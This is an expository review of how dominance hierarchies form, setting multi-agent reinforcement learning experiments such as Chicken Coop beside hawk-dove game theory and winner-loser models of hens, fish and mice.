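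The number of separate policies matters as well. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues show that when two players learn separately, the balanced point attracts them only as long as they are exactly equal. In a single population, or among agents that share one policy and can't tell each other apart, p and q are the same number, so no difference can grow. Garrido-Merchán works through a hawk-dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, in which evolution leads to a stable mixture of half hawks and half doves. Garrido-Merchán's conclusion that self-interested agents trained over a contested resource will settle at such a ratio is right for a single population or a shared policy, but it doesn't carry over to agents that learn separately.

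### Dominance as a convention

Biologists had already found that a meaningless difference can settle a contest. They came to the problem by asking why animals of the same species so rarely injure each other. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, recount that John Maynard Smith and George Price studied this question in 1973 by simulating five fighting strategies on a computer. The winning strategy, "retaliator", displays harmlessly and fights dangerously only if its opponent does. Strictly speaking, the 1973 paper did not study the hawk-dove game, although people often credit it with that game.

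In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) asked which strategy in a contest is *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that once a whole population follows it, no rare mutant with another strategy can spread. If the prize is worth V and an injury costs D, with D larger than V, animals that can't see any difference between themselves should fight with probability V/D.

They then let the animals see who had arrived first, and assumed that this made no difference to their strength or to the value of the prize. The mixture was no longer stable, and two strategies replaced it, "fight if you were first, retreat if you were late" and its reverse. Each is stable once everyone follows it, because an animal that breaks the rule meets an opponent that will fight.

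Selten (1988), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, first published in 1980, proved more generally that if two opponents always have different roles, a stable strategy can't involve random choice in either role. Without roles, a random mixture is stable because mutants that fight more do badly when they meet each other. But a mutant that fights more only when it arrives first never meets another first arrival, so it avoids that disadvantage.

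Each of these rules is a *convention*, a stable arrangement that everyone does best to follow as long as the others do, though a different one would have worked as well. Driving on the left is one example. The split between A and B is another, because B could just as well have become the hawk. A and B don't need to see who arrived first, since each has its own policy and always meets the same rival.

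Arbitrary conventions have been hard to find in animals. Leimar and McNamara describe a field experiment with speckled wood butterflies, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight. A researcher netted the owner of a patch and released it after another male had moved in, and the new owner always won. In later observations, however, returning owners usually won their patches back. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners tend to win mainly because they are stronger or value the place more. Identical software agents are a cleaner test of such conventions, because neither explanation can apply at the start.

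A convention based on arrival is also better than dominance for the animal that yields. An animal that is late today may be first tomorrow, and with the Chicken payoffs it would average 1.5 if it were first half the time. In a dominance relationship, the same individual always yields. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that animals should not respect such an arrangement when winning is essential for breeding. An animal that always yields would then have no offspring, so it risks almost nothing by fighting. Grafen called this the "desperado effect".

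The desperado effect can't arise in Chicken with fixed payoffs. B loses 2 by yielding to a hawk and 10 by fighting one, however often it has yielded before. If a long run of defeats made yielding as bad as fighting, B would have no reason to give way, and the convention would break down.

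## Does a whole group of learners form a pecking order?

In 2024, Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of six identical agents to play Chicken with each other, and every group settled into a pecking order. The agents received only the game's payoffs, with no reward for rank or for winning. The hierarchies depended on each agent being able to see which opponent it was facing.

### Six agents in a coop

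In each episode of the Chicken Coop environment, the program splits the six agents into three random pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken with the same payoffs as before. Before choosing, an agent sees only a number that identifies its opponent. It doesn't see what happens in the other pairs, and it has no memory of earlier rounds beyond what its network has learned from them.

Each agent has its own network, trained with a standard version of PPO. The agents update their policies after every 512 episodes, by which time any two of them have met about 100 times. Each episode is a single round, so the discount factor of 0.99 makes no difference, and only the reward in that round affects what an agent learns from its choice. An agent in Chicken Coop therefore can't learn to accept a damaging fight in one round so that its rival will yield in a later one, whereas an agent in Gathering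 could learn to give up apples now to have more later.

Rachum and colleagues set the threshold for a dominance relationship at a difference of 0.55 in aggressiveness.

### Three hundred populations

Rachum and colleagues report in a shorter version of the paper that all 300 runs ended in a dominance hierarchy. The agents' overall aggressiveness settled at roughly evenly spaced levels because each agent mostly plays hawk against the rivals it dominates and dove against the others. Its overall aggressiveness therefore depends on how many rivals it dominates. The steps between levels should be fifths, not sixths as Rachum and colleagues describe them, since each agent has only five rivals.

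The table shows the value of each rank, calculated from the payoffs rather than measured. It assumes a linear hierarchy in which every pair has fully settled.

| Rivals dominated | Rounds played as hawk | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0% | −2.0 |

If all six agents instead played hawk with the balanced probability of 5/13, each would average −0.77. Only the bottom agent does worse than that in the hierarchy.

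Which agent ended up at the top was arbitrary. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Most of these appeared in only one population, and none appeared in more than three. Random ordering would produce almost the same number. Six agents can form 720 linear orders, and if 283 populations each drew one at random, we would expect about 234 different orders. The other 17 populations had hierarchies that contained cycles, and if each of these was different, the expected total would be 251. So there is no sign that the environment favoured particular agents.

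The small number of cycles is harder to explain. Six agents form 15 pairs, which allow 32,768 possible hierarchies, and only about 2 per cent of these are linear. If the pairs had settled independently, nearly all the populations would have contained a cycle. What an agent learned about one opponent must therefore have affected how it played against others.

### When agents can't tell each other apart

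Rachum and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchies depended on agents recognising their opponents. They replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a fixed share of observations, from none to all in steps of 10 per cent, and trained ten new populations at each level. Differences in aggressiveness within pairs were larger when agents could identify their opponents more accurately. Because they changed only the accuracy of the observation, this is good evidence that recognition helps to cause the hierarchy.

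Rachum and colleagues don't work out what agents should learn when the number is pure noise, but a calculation from their payoffs gives an answer. An agent that can't tell its opponents apart has a single probability of playing hawk, which it uses against everyone. Suppose that k of the six agents always play hawk and the others always play dove. A dove meets a hawk in k/5 of its rounds and a hawk meets another hawk in (k − 1)/5 of them, so the gain from playing hawk instead of dove is

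for a dove: 5 − 13k/5

for a hawk: 5 − 13(k − 1)/5.

The group is stable if a dove would lose by becoming a hawk and a hawk would lose by becoming a dove. With one hawk, a dove would gain 2.4 by switching. With three hawks, each hawk would gain 0.2 by switching. Both conditions hold only with two hawks (k = 2), so theory predicts that two learners will always play hawk and four will always play dove.

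Such a group has two classes but no ranking within either. The two hawks fight whenever they meet, and the doves always yield to each other. The hawks average 2 per round and the doves −0.8. The group average is about 0.13, compared with 1.5 in a linear hierarchy. Most of the difference comes from the fights between the hawks, which one of them could avoid if it recognized the other.

A much larger simulation supports the prediction. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, paired 200,000 independent learners at random for single rounds of a hawk-dove game, without telling them whom they faced. The population split into agents that nearly always played hawk and agents that nearly always played dove. The population average matched the balanced mixture, although few individuals played it. The split was slow, and after 10,000 steps it was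 still unclear whether every agent would settle.

A group of six would probably learn slowly too. When there are already two hawks, a dove that switches to hawk loses only 0.2 per round, whereas the subordinate in a settled pair whose members recognise each other would lose 8. Without recognition, the last few agents therefore have little incentive to settle as either hawks or doves.

Under this prediction, a pair can also have a dominance relationship without recognition. Each of the two hawks dominates each of the four doves, so 8 of the 15 pairs would still pass the threshold of 0.55. The average difference in aggressiveness would fall from about 1 to about 0.53. The trend that Rachum and colleagues report fits this, but they give no figures for the two ends of the curve. If the average at full noise was close to zero, either the agents stayed near the balanced mixture or training ended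 before they separated.

Rachum and colleagues present the experiment as a test of an earlier proposal by Tomlinson, a member of the team, that agents need to perceive their opponents to form social relationships. That proposal is too strong under the team's own definition of dominance. The agents need recognition only to form a complete ranking, in which an agent presses against one rival and yields to another.

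Animals could do this without knowing each other individually if a visible difference, such as size, predicted who would win. But the biologist Elizabeth Hobson, quoted in University of Cincinnati's *Unlocking the mysteries of the pecking order* (2022), found no strong link between size and dominance in monk parakeets, and suggests that the birds may have to recognise their rivals and remember past fights. Identical agents don't differ in size, and in Chicken Coop the only clue is the opponent's number.

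### How the order is enforced

Once an agent has learned to play hawk against a subordinate, it also punishes any challenge from that subordinate. A subordinate that tries hawk will usually meet a hawk and lose 10 instead of 2, so its next revision makes it less likely to play hawk against that opponent. Rachum and colleagues therefore describe every agent except the lowest-ranked as an enforcer of the hierarchy.

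The word "enforcer" can be misleading because both agents choose at the same moment, so the dominant agent isn't responding to the challenge. It plays hawk because hawk has usually earned it 5 against this opponent. The dominant agent also loses more from a challenge than the challenger does, 15 (getting −10 instead of 5) compared with 8.

A subordinate could in principle use this to its advantage. If it played hawk in more than 5/13 of their rounds, the dominant would do better by yielding, and if the subordinate persisted long enough, the relationship might reverse. But the subordinate would lose reward in nearly every round until then. Because it learns only from the reward in each round, the prospect of a later gain can't lead it to accept those losses.

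Each agent also enforces only its own relationships, because it can't see what happens in other pairs and so can't punish a low-ranking agent for challenging someone else. The hierarchy lasts because each of the 15 separate relationships lasts.

Consistent behaviour can shape what others learn even when nobody intends it to. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, give an example in which five individuals choose between two actions. Each receives one point for every other member that chose the opposite action. If all five choose at random with equal probability, each averages 2 points. If one instead always chooses the second action, the four learners adjust until they choose it a third of the time, when both actions earn them the same average score. The consistent individual then averages 8/3 points, because its behaviour has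 moved the others towards the first action, which benefits it. An agent in Chicken Coop that always plays hawk has the same kind of effect on a learner that meets it.

### Passing the order to newcomers

Rachum and colleagues used this effect to pass a hierarchy on. They took ten trained populations, moved some agents from each into a group with untrained newcomers, and trained the newcomers. The experienced agents treated each newcomer as if it were the agent that had previously carried its number. After training, the experimenters counted how many of the relationships between newcomers matched the original hierarchy. They repeated this 30 times for each trained population and each number of experienced agents.

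With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80 per cent, or about five of the six relationships among the newcomers. We would expect three to match by chance.

The newcomers could learn this from how the experienced agents treat them, even though the experienced agents never show them how to treat each other. Suppose the original order was A, B, C, D, E, F, and that B and D are the experienced agents. Both yield to the new A, so it learns to press. Both press against the new E and F, which learn to yield. B presses against the new C, while D yields to it. If the newcomers carry some of this behavior over to opponents they know less well, A will tend to dominate C, and C will tend to dominate E and F, as in the original order. Only E and F have been treated identically, so chance must decide which of them dominates the other.

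This explanation roughly predicts the median of 80 per cent that Rachum and colleagues reported. The prediction assumes that the original order was linear, that newcomers always end up in the right order if at least one experienced agent treated them differently, and that chance decides the rest. Averaged over all possible choices of two experienced agents, 75 per cent of the relationships should then match, and the median should be five out of six. Two experienced agents could therefore produce the reported median by transmitting only their own places in the hierarchy, as long as learning carries over from one opponent to another. A direct test would compare newcomers that the experienced agents treated alike with newcomers that they treated differently.

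Rachum and colleagues suggest that the newcomers could teach a third population, which could teach a fourth, so that the hierarchy would continue indefinitely after all the original agents were gone. They didn't run this experiment, and errors would probably accumulate. If each relationship independently had an 80 per cent chance of being preserved at each handover and was otherwise reversed, 68 per cent would match the original after two handovers and 61 per cent after three. Later populations would still have hierarchies, but these would resemble the first one less and less. Keeping more of the experienced agents at each step should slow the drift.

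### Are these the hierarchies of hens and mice?

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with 14 groups of four white Leghorn hens, which other researchers had watched for two days. In both cases, individuals tended to keep their rank, and higher-ranked ones were more aggressive on average.

The resemblance is real but is little evidence of how either hierarchy arose. For this comparison, Rachum and colleagues included only the populations with linear hierarchies. In a linear hierarchy where the dominant presses and the subordinate yields, aggressiveness has to fall with each step down in rank. Any process that produced such a hierarchy would give the same pattern, including fixed differences in strength. Rachum and colleagues also made the comparison visually, and they acknowledge considerable differences in method between the two experiments.

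The comparison with mice seems to be a stricter test because it concerns cycles. Rachum and colleagues used records of 20 groups of 12 male mice observed for 22 days, along with 30 new populations of 12 agents. For each rank, they calculated how often one individual held it alone rather than tied with others in a cycle. In both mice and agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be in a cycle.

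But Rachum and colleagues chose the learning rate for this experiment to make the agents as similar to the mice as possible. The learning rate sets how much each revision changes the policy, and they used a value 15 times the one in the main experiment. A match obtained this way can show that the model can resemble mice, but it is weak evidence that mice and agents form hierarchies in the same way. A stronger test would be to choose the learning rate using some of the mouse groups and then check how well the model predicts the others.

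Counting also explains why cycles were rarest at the ends. A cyclic trio takes up three neighbouring ranks. Among 12 ranks it can fit in ten places, only one of which includes the top rank, while three include any given middle rank. If a single cyclic trio were equally likely to fall in any of these places, it would involve a given middle rank three times as often as the top or bottom rank. A mostly linear order with a few cycles is therefore enough to produce the shared pattern, without any other common mechanism.

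### Limits and later work

Rachum and colleagues used only PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout, to avoid confusing the effects of different learning methods. Their results therefore don't show how other algorithms would behave in the same group.

High rank also carries no disadvantage in Chicken Coop, whereas a dominant animal may face extra risks. Rachum and colleagues propose adding a penalty for dominance. Based on the game's payoffs, a small penalty wouldn't remove the incentive to dominate. If an agent lost an extra 2 points every time it played hawk, playing hawk against a dove would still earn it 3 points instead of 0. The incentive would disappear once the penalty exceeded 5 points.

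In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, the hierarchies became unstable. Agents kept a rank for some time, then settled at another. Rachum and colleagues liken this to rank changes in animals. Grethen, Gómez and Toscano (2023) studied such changes in maturing chickens in *Coup in the coop*. Strauss and Shizuka note in *The dynamics of dominance* that biologists know hierarchies change but usually treat them as static for practical reasons. The agents don't mature, so their changes of rank must come from learning. Large updates can move a policy away from a stable outcome that smaller ones would preserve.

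The choice of game limits the result further. Rachum and colleagues define dominance for games with two stable lopsided equilibria, and train their agents in the simplest game that has them. The experiment shows how a group can turn conflicts of this kind into a hierarchy, but not that agents competing for food in a richer world would face such conflicts. In Gathering, the conflicts were usually Prisoner's Dilemmas. Rachum's agents could also only press or yield, so they couldn't walk away from an opponent or work together.

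A study of two agents partly addresses the worries about the algorithm and the game. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained deep Q-networks to cross to the opposite side of a grid. Each agent received a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for each step. One agent learned to go straight across, and the other learned to step aside or wait. Their starting positions were symmetrical, and the agent that happened to find the reward first was the one that learned to go straight. The task led to the same split even though the agents had no choice labelled hawk or dove. But two agents can't show whether a group forms a ranking, and Reddi and Vinnicombe don't say how many times they repeated the training.

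Bouteiller and colleagues tested another extension proposed by Rachum and colleagues, agents that take their opponents' learning into account. Such an agent might play hawk to teach a rival to yield, which the agents in Chicken Coop could not learn to do. When half the learners in a population had this ability, those learners were no more likely than the rest to become hawks. They probably had little to gain from teaching, because opponents were anonymous and paired at random, so an agent may never again meet an opponent it has taught to yield. The same learners could behave differently in a group of six that meet repeatedly and recognise each other.

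In another recent study of emergent hierarchies, Mao and Tino's *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026), agents inherit an ability score and follow fixed rules that make more able agents more likely to lead a group and receive more of its food. Stable hierarchies formed reliably only when mutations were large enough to keep producing differences in ability. Chicken Coop doesn't need mutations because its agents develop differences as they learn. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) ranks agents by how strongly the others' actions depend on them, which identifies leaders and followers but not who yields a contested resource.

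No independent team appears to have repeated the six-agent experiment, and Rachum's list of papers includes no later study of dominance hierarchies. The experiment would be easy to try to repeat because the public code, *Chicken Coop*, includes the commands for the 300 populations, the test of recognition and the transfer to newcomers. Running it with a second algorithm, and recording every pair when the agents can't recognise each other, would test the main result and the prediction of two hawks and four doves.

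## Why do groups form a line, and what do winner and loser effects explain?

If a coin toss settled every pair in a group, the group would seldom form a line. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, give the chance of a linear hierarchy among n animals as

n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2).

The top of the fraction is the number of possible linear orders, and the bottom is the number of ways the pairs could settle. The chance of a linear order falls from 37.5 per cent for four animals to 2.2 per cent for six and 0.24 per cent for seven.

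Animals form lines much more often than chance would predict. Lindquist and Chase (2009), in *Data-Based Analysis of Winner-Loser Models of Hierarchy Formation in Animals*, report that all 14 groups of four hens became linear. Coin tosses would produce that result about once in a million tries. In *Rapid changes in plasma corticosterone and medial amygdala transcriptome profiles* (2025), researchers regrouped male mice by their previous rank, so that former top males met only other top males, and so on down. All 52 new groups formed linear hierarchies within 70 minutes.

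Something must therefore make the relationships within a group consistent. The animals may differ in strength before they meet, or early fights may change the outcomes of later ones.

### Why differences in strength are rarely enough

A group would form a line if the strongest animal beat everyone, the next strongest beat everyone else, and so on. According to *Modelling dominance hierarchies under winner and loser effects* (Kura, Broom and Kandler, 2015), H. G. Landau showed mathematically in 1951 that traits such as age or size could not produce hierarchies like those in nature by themselves, but that adding the effects of past wins and losses could.

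A calculation shows the difficulty, assuming that the animals are evenly spaced in fighting ability and that each pair settles its relationship in a single fight. If an animal beats the next one down 60 per cent of the time, its odds of winning that fight are 1.5 to 1. The calculation multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each further step, so they are 2.25 to 1 when the opponent is two steps down.

| Chance of beating the animal one step weaker | Four animals form a line | Six animals form a line |
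|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 47% | 10% |
| 75% | 76% | 54% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% |

A modest advantage does little to make a group of six form a line. The bottom row requires enormous differences in strength, since the strongest of the six would have odds of 59,049 to 1 of beating the weakest. Real animals are also unlikely to be evenly spaced in strength. Most are near the average, as van Haeringen and Hemelrijk point out, so many pairs are closely matched, and the problem gets worse in larger groups.

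Smaller differences in strength would be enough if each pair fought many times and the winner of most fights counted as dominant. But if an animal wins only 60 per cent of its fights, its opponent hasn't learned to yield. Strength alone would then rank animals by their winning records without producing the settled relationships that hens have.

### How one fight can affect the next

A *winner effect* means that a win raises an individual's chance of winning its next contest, even against an opponent it has never met. A *loser effect* means that a loss lowers that chance. To test for these effects, researchers usually arrange for an animal to win or lose and then match it with a new opponent.

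Loser effects appear to be more common than winner effects and to last longer. Lindquist and Chase found in their review that a loser effect may last for a day or two. Only some species show a winner effect, and it may fade within an hour. Kura and colleagues describe an experiment with copperhead snakes in which previous losers retreated from every fight, while previous winners won six of their next ten contests, about what chance would produce.

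Eric Bonabeau and colleagues built a simple model of these effects in the 1990s. Every animal has a score F, which starts at zero. When animals i and j fight, i wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−η(F(i) − F(j))]),

where η sets how much a difference in scores matters. The winner's score then rises by a fixed amount and the loser's falls by a fixed amount. In the full model, the scores also affect whether two animals that meet will fight at all.

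An example with three animals shows how this leads to a line. Let η be 1, and let each win add one point and each loss subtract one. A and B are evenly matched, and A happens to win, so A has 1 point, B has −1 and C has 0. C has not fought yet, but it now has a 27 per cent chance of beating A and a 73 per cent chance of beating B.

Suppose A meets C next. If A wins, the trio can't become cyclic, whatever happens between B and C. If C wins, which has a 27 per cent chance, C has 1 point, A has 0 and B has −1. The trio then becomes cyclic only if B beats C, which has a 12 per cent chance. The chance of a cycle is therefore 0.27 × 0.12, or about 3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for coin tosses.

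The next table repeats the calculation with each effect removed, and for both possible orders of the remaining contests.

| Effects present | Chance of a cycle if A meets C next | Chance of a cycle if B meets C next |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 25% |
| Winner effect only | 7% | 13% |
| Loser effect only | 13% | 7% |
| Both | 3% | 3% |

Either effect alone makes cycles less common, and together they almost eliminate them, even though A, B and C started out identical. This happens because the result of one fight changes the odds in fights with other animals, so the three relationships are no longer independent.

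In *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors* (Hermanussen, Dammhahn and colleagues, 2023), a simulation of 12 animals gave a similar result. Each animal began with the same number of tokens. In each contest, the program pooled the two rivals' tokens and drew two at random, and an animal won if both were its own. When past results had no effect, some cyclic trios remained after 30 rounds in which every animal met every other. When winners gained a token and losers gave one up, cyclic trios almost disappeared.

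Hermanussen and colleagues also ran a version in which one animal started with extra tokens. The hierarchies had much the same structure, so it is hard to tell from a finished hierarchy whether its members started out equal.

Past results can also fade. Pósfai and D'Souza (2018), in *Talent and experience shape competitive social hierarchies*, describe a version of Bonabeau's model in which a win adds δ points and every score then shrinks by a fraction μ at each step. For two equally able animals, a lasting difference can develop only if

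μ < δβ/2,

where β has the same role as η above. If the scores shrink faster than this, the animals return to equality. Heavy exploration has a similar effect on two learners in Chicken, since it keeps them at the balanced outcome.

Pósfai and D'Souza then gave the animals different levels of talent. Strong reinforcement made their relationships more stable, but it also let a less talented animal stay on top after early wins. They cite an experiment with captive macaques in which researchers introduced the animals one at a time. Rank correlated with time spent in the group at 0.61, so history mattered a good deal there.

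### Winning and losing separately

Lee Dugatkin's 1997 model also lets an animal refuse to fight. An animal fights only if its fighting ability is at least θ times its starting value. If both animals fight, each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined ability. A win multiplies an animal's ability by 1 + W, and a loss or a retreat multiplies it by 1 − L. Dugatkin set θ to 1 and simulated groups of four for 1,000 encounters.

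A winner effect alone gave every animal a clear rank, whereas a loser effect alone produced one dominant animal but left the ranks below it unclear.

The difference follows from the rules. If L is positive and W is zero, an animal that loses once falls below the threshold and stays there. Each real fight therefore takes one animal out of fighting, so only three of the 1,000 encounters are real fights. The undefeated animal dominates the other three, which retreat whenever they meet each other.

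Dugatkin ran each combination of W and L only once. Kura and colleagues ran each one 10,000 times and found that the average hierarchy was nearly linear in every case. But their linearity index excludes encounters in which both animals retreat, so with a loser effect alone, the order of the lower ranks depends on the few encounters before those animals gave up fighting.

In a later version, the animals could estimate their opponents' ability as well as their own. Clear linear hierarchies formed even when the estimates were wrong by up to 75 per cent.

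### Adding space

Charlotte Hemelrijk's DomWorld combines winner and loser effects with movement. Each agent has a dominance value, and its chance of winning a fight is its share of the two agents' combined values. After the fight, the winner's value rises by

StepDom × (1 − the winner's chance of winning),

and the loser's value falls by the same amount. StepDom is a number that stands for the intensity of aggression. If it is 1, a favourite with an 80 per cent chance gains 0.2 by winning, while an outsider with a 20 per cent chance gains 0.8.

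Losers flee, so they spend more time at the edge of the group, while dominant agents gather near the centre. Agents of similar rank therefore tend to be close together and to fight each other more often. Hemelrijk argues that this stabilizes the hierarchy, because an agent has fewer chances to beat one ranked far above it.

None of the agents in these models tries to maximize anything. Rachum and colleagues make this point about DomWorld, whose agents receive no reward, and it also applies to Bonabeau's and Dugatkin's models. An agent's score falls after a loss because a programmer chose that rule, and the agent would keep following it even if fighting brought no food. The models therefore don't explain why the result of one fight should affect the next.

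### Do fish and hens follow these rules?

In 2002, Ivan Chase, Craig Tovey and colleagues formed the same groups of fish twice to test whether differences between animals determine their ranks. As Chase and Lindquist describe the experiment, groups of four cichlids formed a hierarchy, spent two weeks apart, long enough to forget each other, and then met again. If these differences determined rank, the fish should have returned to the same places, but 73 per cent of the groups formed a different order.

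The remaining 27 per cent is still much more than chance would produce. Four animals have 24 possible linear orders, so a group would repeat its first order by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Differences between the fish evidently influenced their ranks but did not fully determine them.

Being in a group made the outcome less predictable. When two fish met twice on their own, the same one dominated both times in 94 per cent of pairs. Among pairs within groups of four, the figure was 75 per cent.

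The loser effect was also weaker in groups. In a cichlid experiment that showed no winner effect, fish that had already lost a contest lost 87 per cent of later contests in isolated pairs but only 59 per cent in groups of four, which was not significantly different from 50 per cent. This is a problem for the winner-loser models, because an effect that weak would do little to put a group in order.

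In *Self-organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population*, Franz, McLean and colleagues (2015) found that past wins and losses affected the later contests of wild male baboons, even though differences between the males also had a strong influence. Past wins and losses had a weaker effect in hybrid males than in yellow baboons.

Lindquist and Chase tested the models on the same 14 groups of hens that Rachum and colleagues later compared with their agents. Observers had recorded every aggressive contact over two days, 7,257 in total, nearly all of them pecks. Lindquist and Chase rewrote each model so that a hen's score depended only on how many pecks it had given and received. This let them check whether the scores predicted which hen in a pair would peck the other.

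None of the three models fitted the hens' results well. In Bonabeau's model, the chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve as the difference in scores grows. The results had roughly this shape, but the hen with the better record won about 10 percentage points less often than the curve predicted. Dugatkin's model has the same kind of curve and the same problem. DomWorld's rule predicts a straight line, but the data formed an S-shaped curve.

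These failures count against the particular formulas more than against the idea of self-reinforcement. Hens with better records were more likely to win, as any winner-loser model would predict, but this would also have been true if some hens were stronger than others.

Lindquist and Chase also concluded that all pairs pecked about equally often, as they would if hens met at random and always fought. But in their own figures, pecks between the two lowest hens made up 11 per cent of the total, and pecks between the second and third made up 21 per cent. An ordinary chi-squared test on the 7,257 pecks gives about 227, not the 0.188 they report, and anything above about 11 would normally count as a significant difference. The test isn't reliable here, because hens often pecked the same victim many times in a row. Still, we would expect few pecks between the two lowest hens if losers avoided each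 other, as they do in Dugatkin's model. Lindquist and Chase tested that model without the option to retreat.

The sequence of pecks was harder for the models to reproduce. Hens attacked in long bursts, and their victims seldom pecked back. Only 138 pecks, or 1.9 per cent, reversed the direction of the previous peck between the same two hens, and half of these came in a group's first 60 interactions. In Lindquist and Chase's simulation of one group, Bonabeau's model fixed the dominance order by the fifth interaction, much too early, while Dugatkin's took more than 300 interactions to produce a clear leader. Lindquist and Chase had tried to choose favourable settings, but others might have done better.

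All three models also leave out individual recognition. An animal's score records how often it has won, but not against whom. Lindquist and Chase cite many species that recognize individuals, including hermit crabs that remembered each other for up to four days after 30 minutes together. They suggest that hens follow the relationships among other hens and may use *transitive inference*, working out from A's victory over B and B's over C that A would beat C.

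### Do hens notice cycles?

Chase and Lindquist later proposed that linear hierarchies result from two rules: every pair interacts, and cyclic trios become transitive much faster than transitive trios become cyclic. In the hen groups, 15 of the 56 trios were cyclic at some point, and all but one of these later became transitive. Cyclic trios lasted 5.2 interactions on average before changing, compared with 54.3 for transitive ones. Chase and Lindquist predict that animals can recognise cycles.

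This evidence is compatible with winner and loser effects, though. In the example with A, B and C, if the trio is cyclic after one contest per pair, each animal has one win and one loss, so all three scores are zero. Whichever pair fights next, there is an even chance that the previous loser will win and break the cycle. If the trio is transitive, the scores are 2, 0 and −2. It becomes cyclic only if the bottom animal beats the top one, which has a 1.8 per cent chance when they meet. Cycles would therefore be short-lived even if no hen noticed them.

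The two rules also come close to restating what they are supposed to explain. A hierarchy in which cycles quickly disappear will be linear most of the time, whatever makes them disappear. Chase and Lindquist accept that the result is not surprising, but argue it shows that we can explain how a line forms without referring to the traits or decisions of particular animals.

*Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (2018), a comparison across species, gives some support to simpler rules. In 77 per cent of groups, the distribution of aggression among the ranks fitted a simple tendency to attack those lower down. In 22 per cent, it suggested that the animals used information about rank in a more complex way. Even the simple tendency requires some recognition, because an animal must have some idea of who is below it.

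### The case for DomWorld

Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk replied that Lindquist and Chase had tested DomWorld without its spatial component. They ran the full model 14 times, with four agents and 518 interactions per run, to match the hen data. They also ran one version in which agents met at random and another in which fights did not change the dominance values.

| | Full model | No space | No winner-loser effect | Hens |
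|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear hierarchy | 98% | 99% | 96% | about 98% |
| Attacks that reversed the previous one in the pair | 3.9% | 7.8% | 8.5% | 1.9% |
| Attacks that were part of a burst | 52% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk conclude that space and the winner-loser effect together are a plausible alternative to sophisticated cognition. The first row is little evidence for this, because they raised StepDom until the model's hierarchy was as linear as the hens'. In the same row, removing either component hardly changed linearity, and the hierarchy was slightly more linear without space. These results don't fit their claim that space is essential for a highly linear hierarchy.

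The other two rows are better evidence, since the model was not tuned to match them. With both components present, agents reversed their attacks about half as often as when either was missing. Space also nearly doubled the share of attacks that came in bursts, presumably because two agents that have just fought are still close together.

The version without a winner-loser effect is less informative than it seems. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk gave its agents fixed dominance values taken from the end of the full model's runs. The agents started with large differences that the effect had already created, and large differences are enough to produce a line. A group with the smaller differences that Landau had in mind might not have formed one.

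Even in the full model, the longest burst was 17 attacks, compared with about 120 in the hens. Only 9 per cent of the model's reversals came in the first 60 interactions, compared with 51 per cent of the hens'. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk suggest that caged hens could not escape their attackers, and that a fight in DomWorld corresponds to several pecks. Observing hens with room to flee would test the first suggestion.

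Simple self-reinforcement is therefore enough to produce a line, but the hen data don't establish that hens rely on it.

### Can a shared network act as a winner-loser effect?

About 93 per cent of the different hierarchies in Chicken Coop were linear, far more than if a coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each pair. Neither differences in strength nor a score that rises with each win can explain this, because the agents have neither. They can't have used transitive inference either, since they never see contests between others.

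A possible explanation, which Rachum and colleagues did not test, is that each agent uses one neural network against all five opponents. When an agent earns 5 by playing hawk against B, learning adjusts the network's weights so that the agent is more likely to play hawk against B again. Some of the same weights affect what it does against C, so it may become more likely to play hawk against C too. After losing points in a fight with B, it may become more likely to yield to C. The agent would then behave like an animal with winner and loser effects, although nobody had programmed them.

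We can write the agent's tendency to play hawk against opponent j as

s + u(j),

where s is the same for all opponents and u(j) applies only to j. If learning changed only the u terms, the 15 pairs would settle independently, and nearly every population would contain a cycle. If it changed only s, the agent would treat all its opponents alike, as it must when it can't recognise them, and the group should divide into two hawks and four doves. A linear ranking of six needs some of each. The shared part makes an agent's relationships agree with each other, and the separate parts let it press against one rival and yield to another.

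This would differ from winner and loser effects in animals in two ways. An animal can learn something about its own strength from a past win, which may be why such effects evolved, but an agent in Chicken Coop can't. Also, a fight between two hawks has no winner. Both agents lose 10, so both may become more likely to yield to their other opponents.

Cycles should also last longer among the agents. Once every pair in a cyclic trio has settled, an agent loses reward if it changes its behaviour towards either of the others, so the cycle is stable. The shared network would therefore have to prevent cycles while relationships were forming, whereas the hens usually broke theirs up within a few interactions.

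A rival explanation is that agents differ before they learn anything, much as animals may differ in strength before they meet. Neural networks normally start with random weights, so one agent may begin slightly more inclined to play hawk against everyone. Small differences grow in Chicken, and the most hawkish agent at the start could end up dominating all the others. The group would then form a line even if no lesson carried over from one opponent to another.

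Changing the networks would test both explanations. An experimenter could give each agent a separate network for each opponent, with its own random starting weights, and leave the rest of the experiment unchanged. If the linear hierarchies depend on sharing one network across opponents, only about 7 of 300 populations should then be linear. To separate the effect of learning from that of the starting weights, the experimenter could return to one network per agent and give all six agents identical starting weights. Mostly linear hierarchies would then favour the winner-loser explanation, while many cycles would suggest that the random differences in starting weights were responsible.

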